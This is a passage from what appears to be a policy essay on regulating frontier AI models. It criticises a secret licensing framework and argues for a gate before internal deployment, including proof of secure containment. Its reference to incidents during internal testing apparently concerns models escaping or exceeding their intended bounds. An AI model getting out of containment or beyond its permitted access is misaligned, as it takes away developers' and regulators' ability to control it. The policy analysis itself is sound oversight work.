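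Secrecy can also weaken licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's framework for frontier models as de facto licensing. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October. If developers and outside researchers can't read the criteria, they can't check whether the tests would catch a sudden capability gain, and they learn little from each decision.

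This reply works against a gate placed only at public release, but it is much weaker against one placed earlier, before a company runs a new model in a dangerous test or gives it wide access to internal systems. Anthropic's August report describes a review process before internal deployment, so at least one developer already has a checkpoint at that stage. The EU code's acceptance decision also covers development and internal use. A law could require proof of secure containment at that point and keep the later duties to reassess, monitor and report. This would cover the stage at which these incidents happened, though it would not stop outsiders from unlocking a new ability after release.
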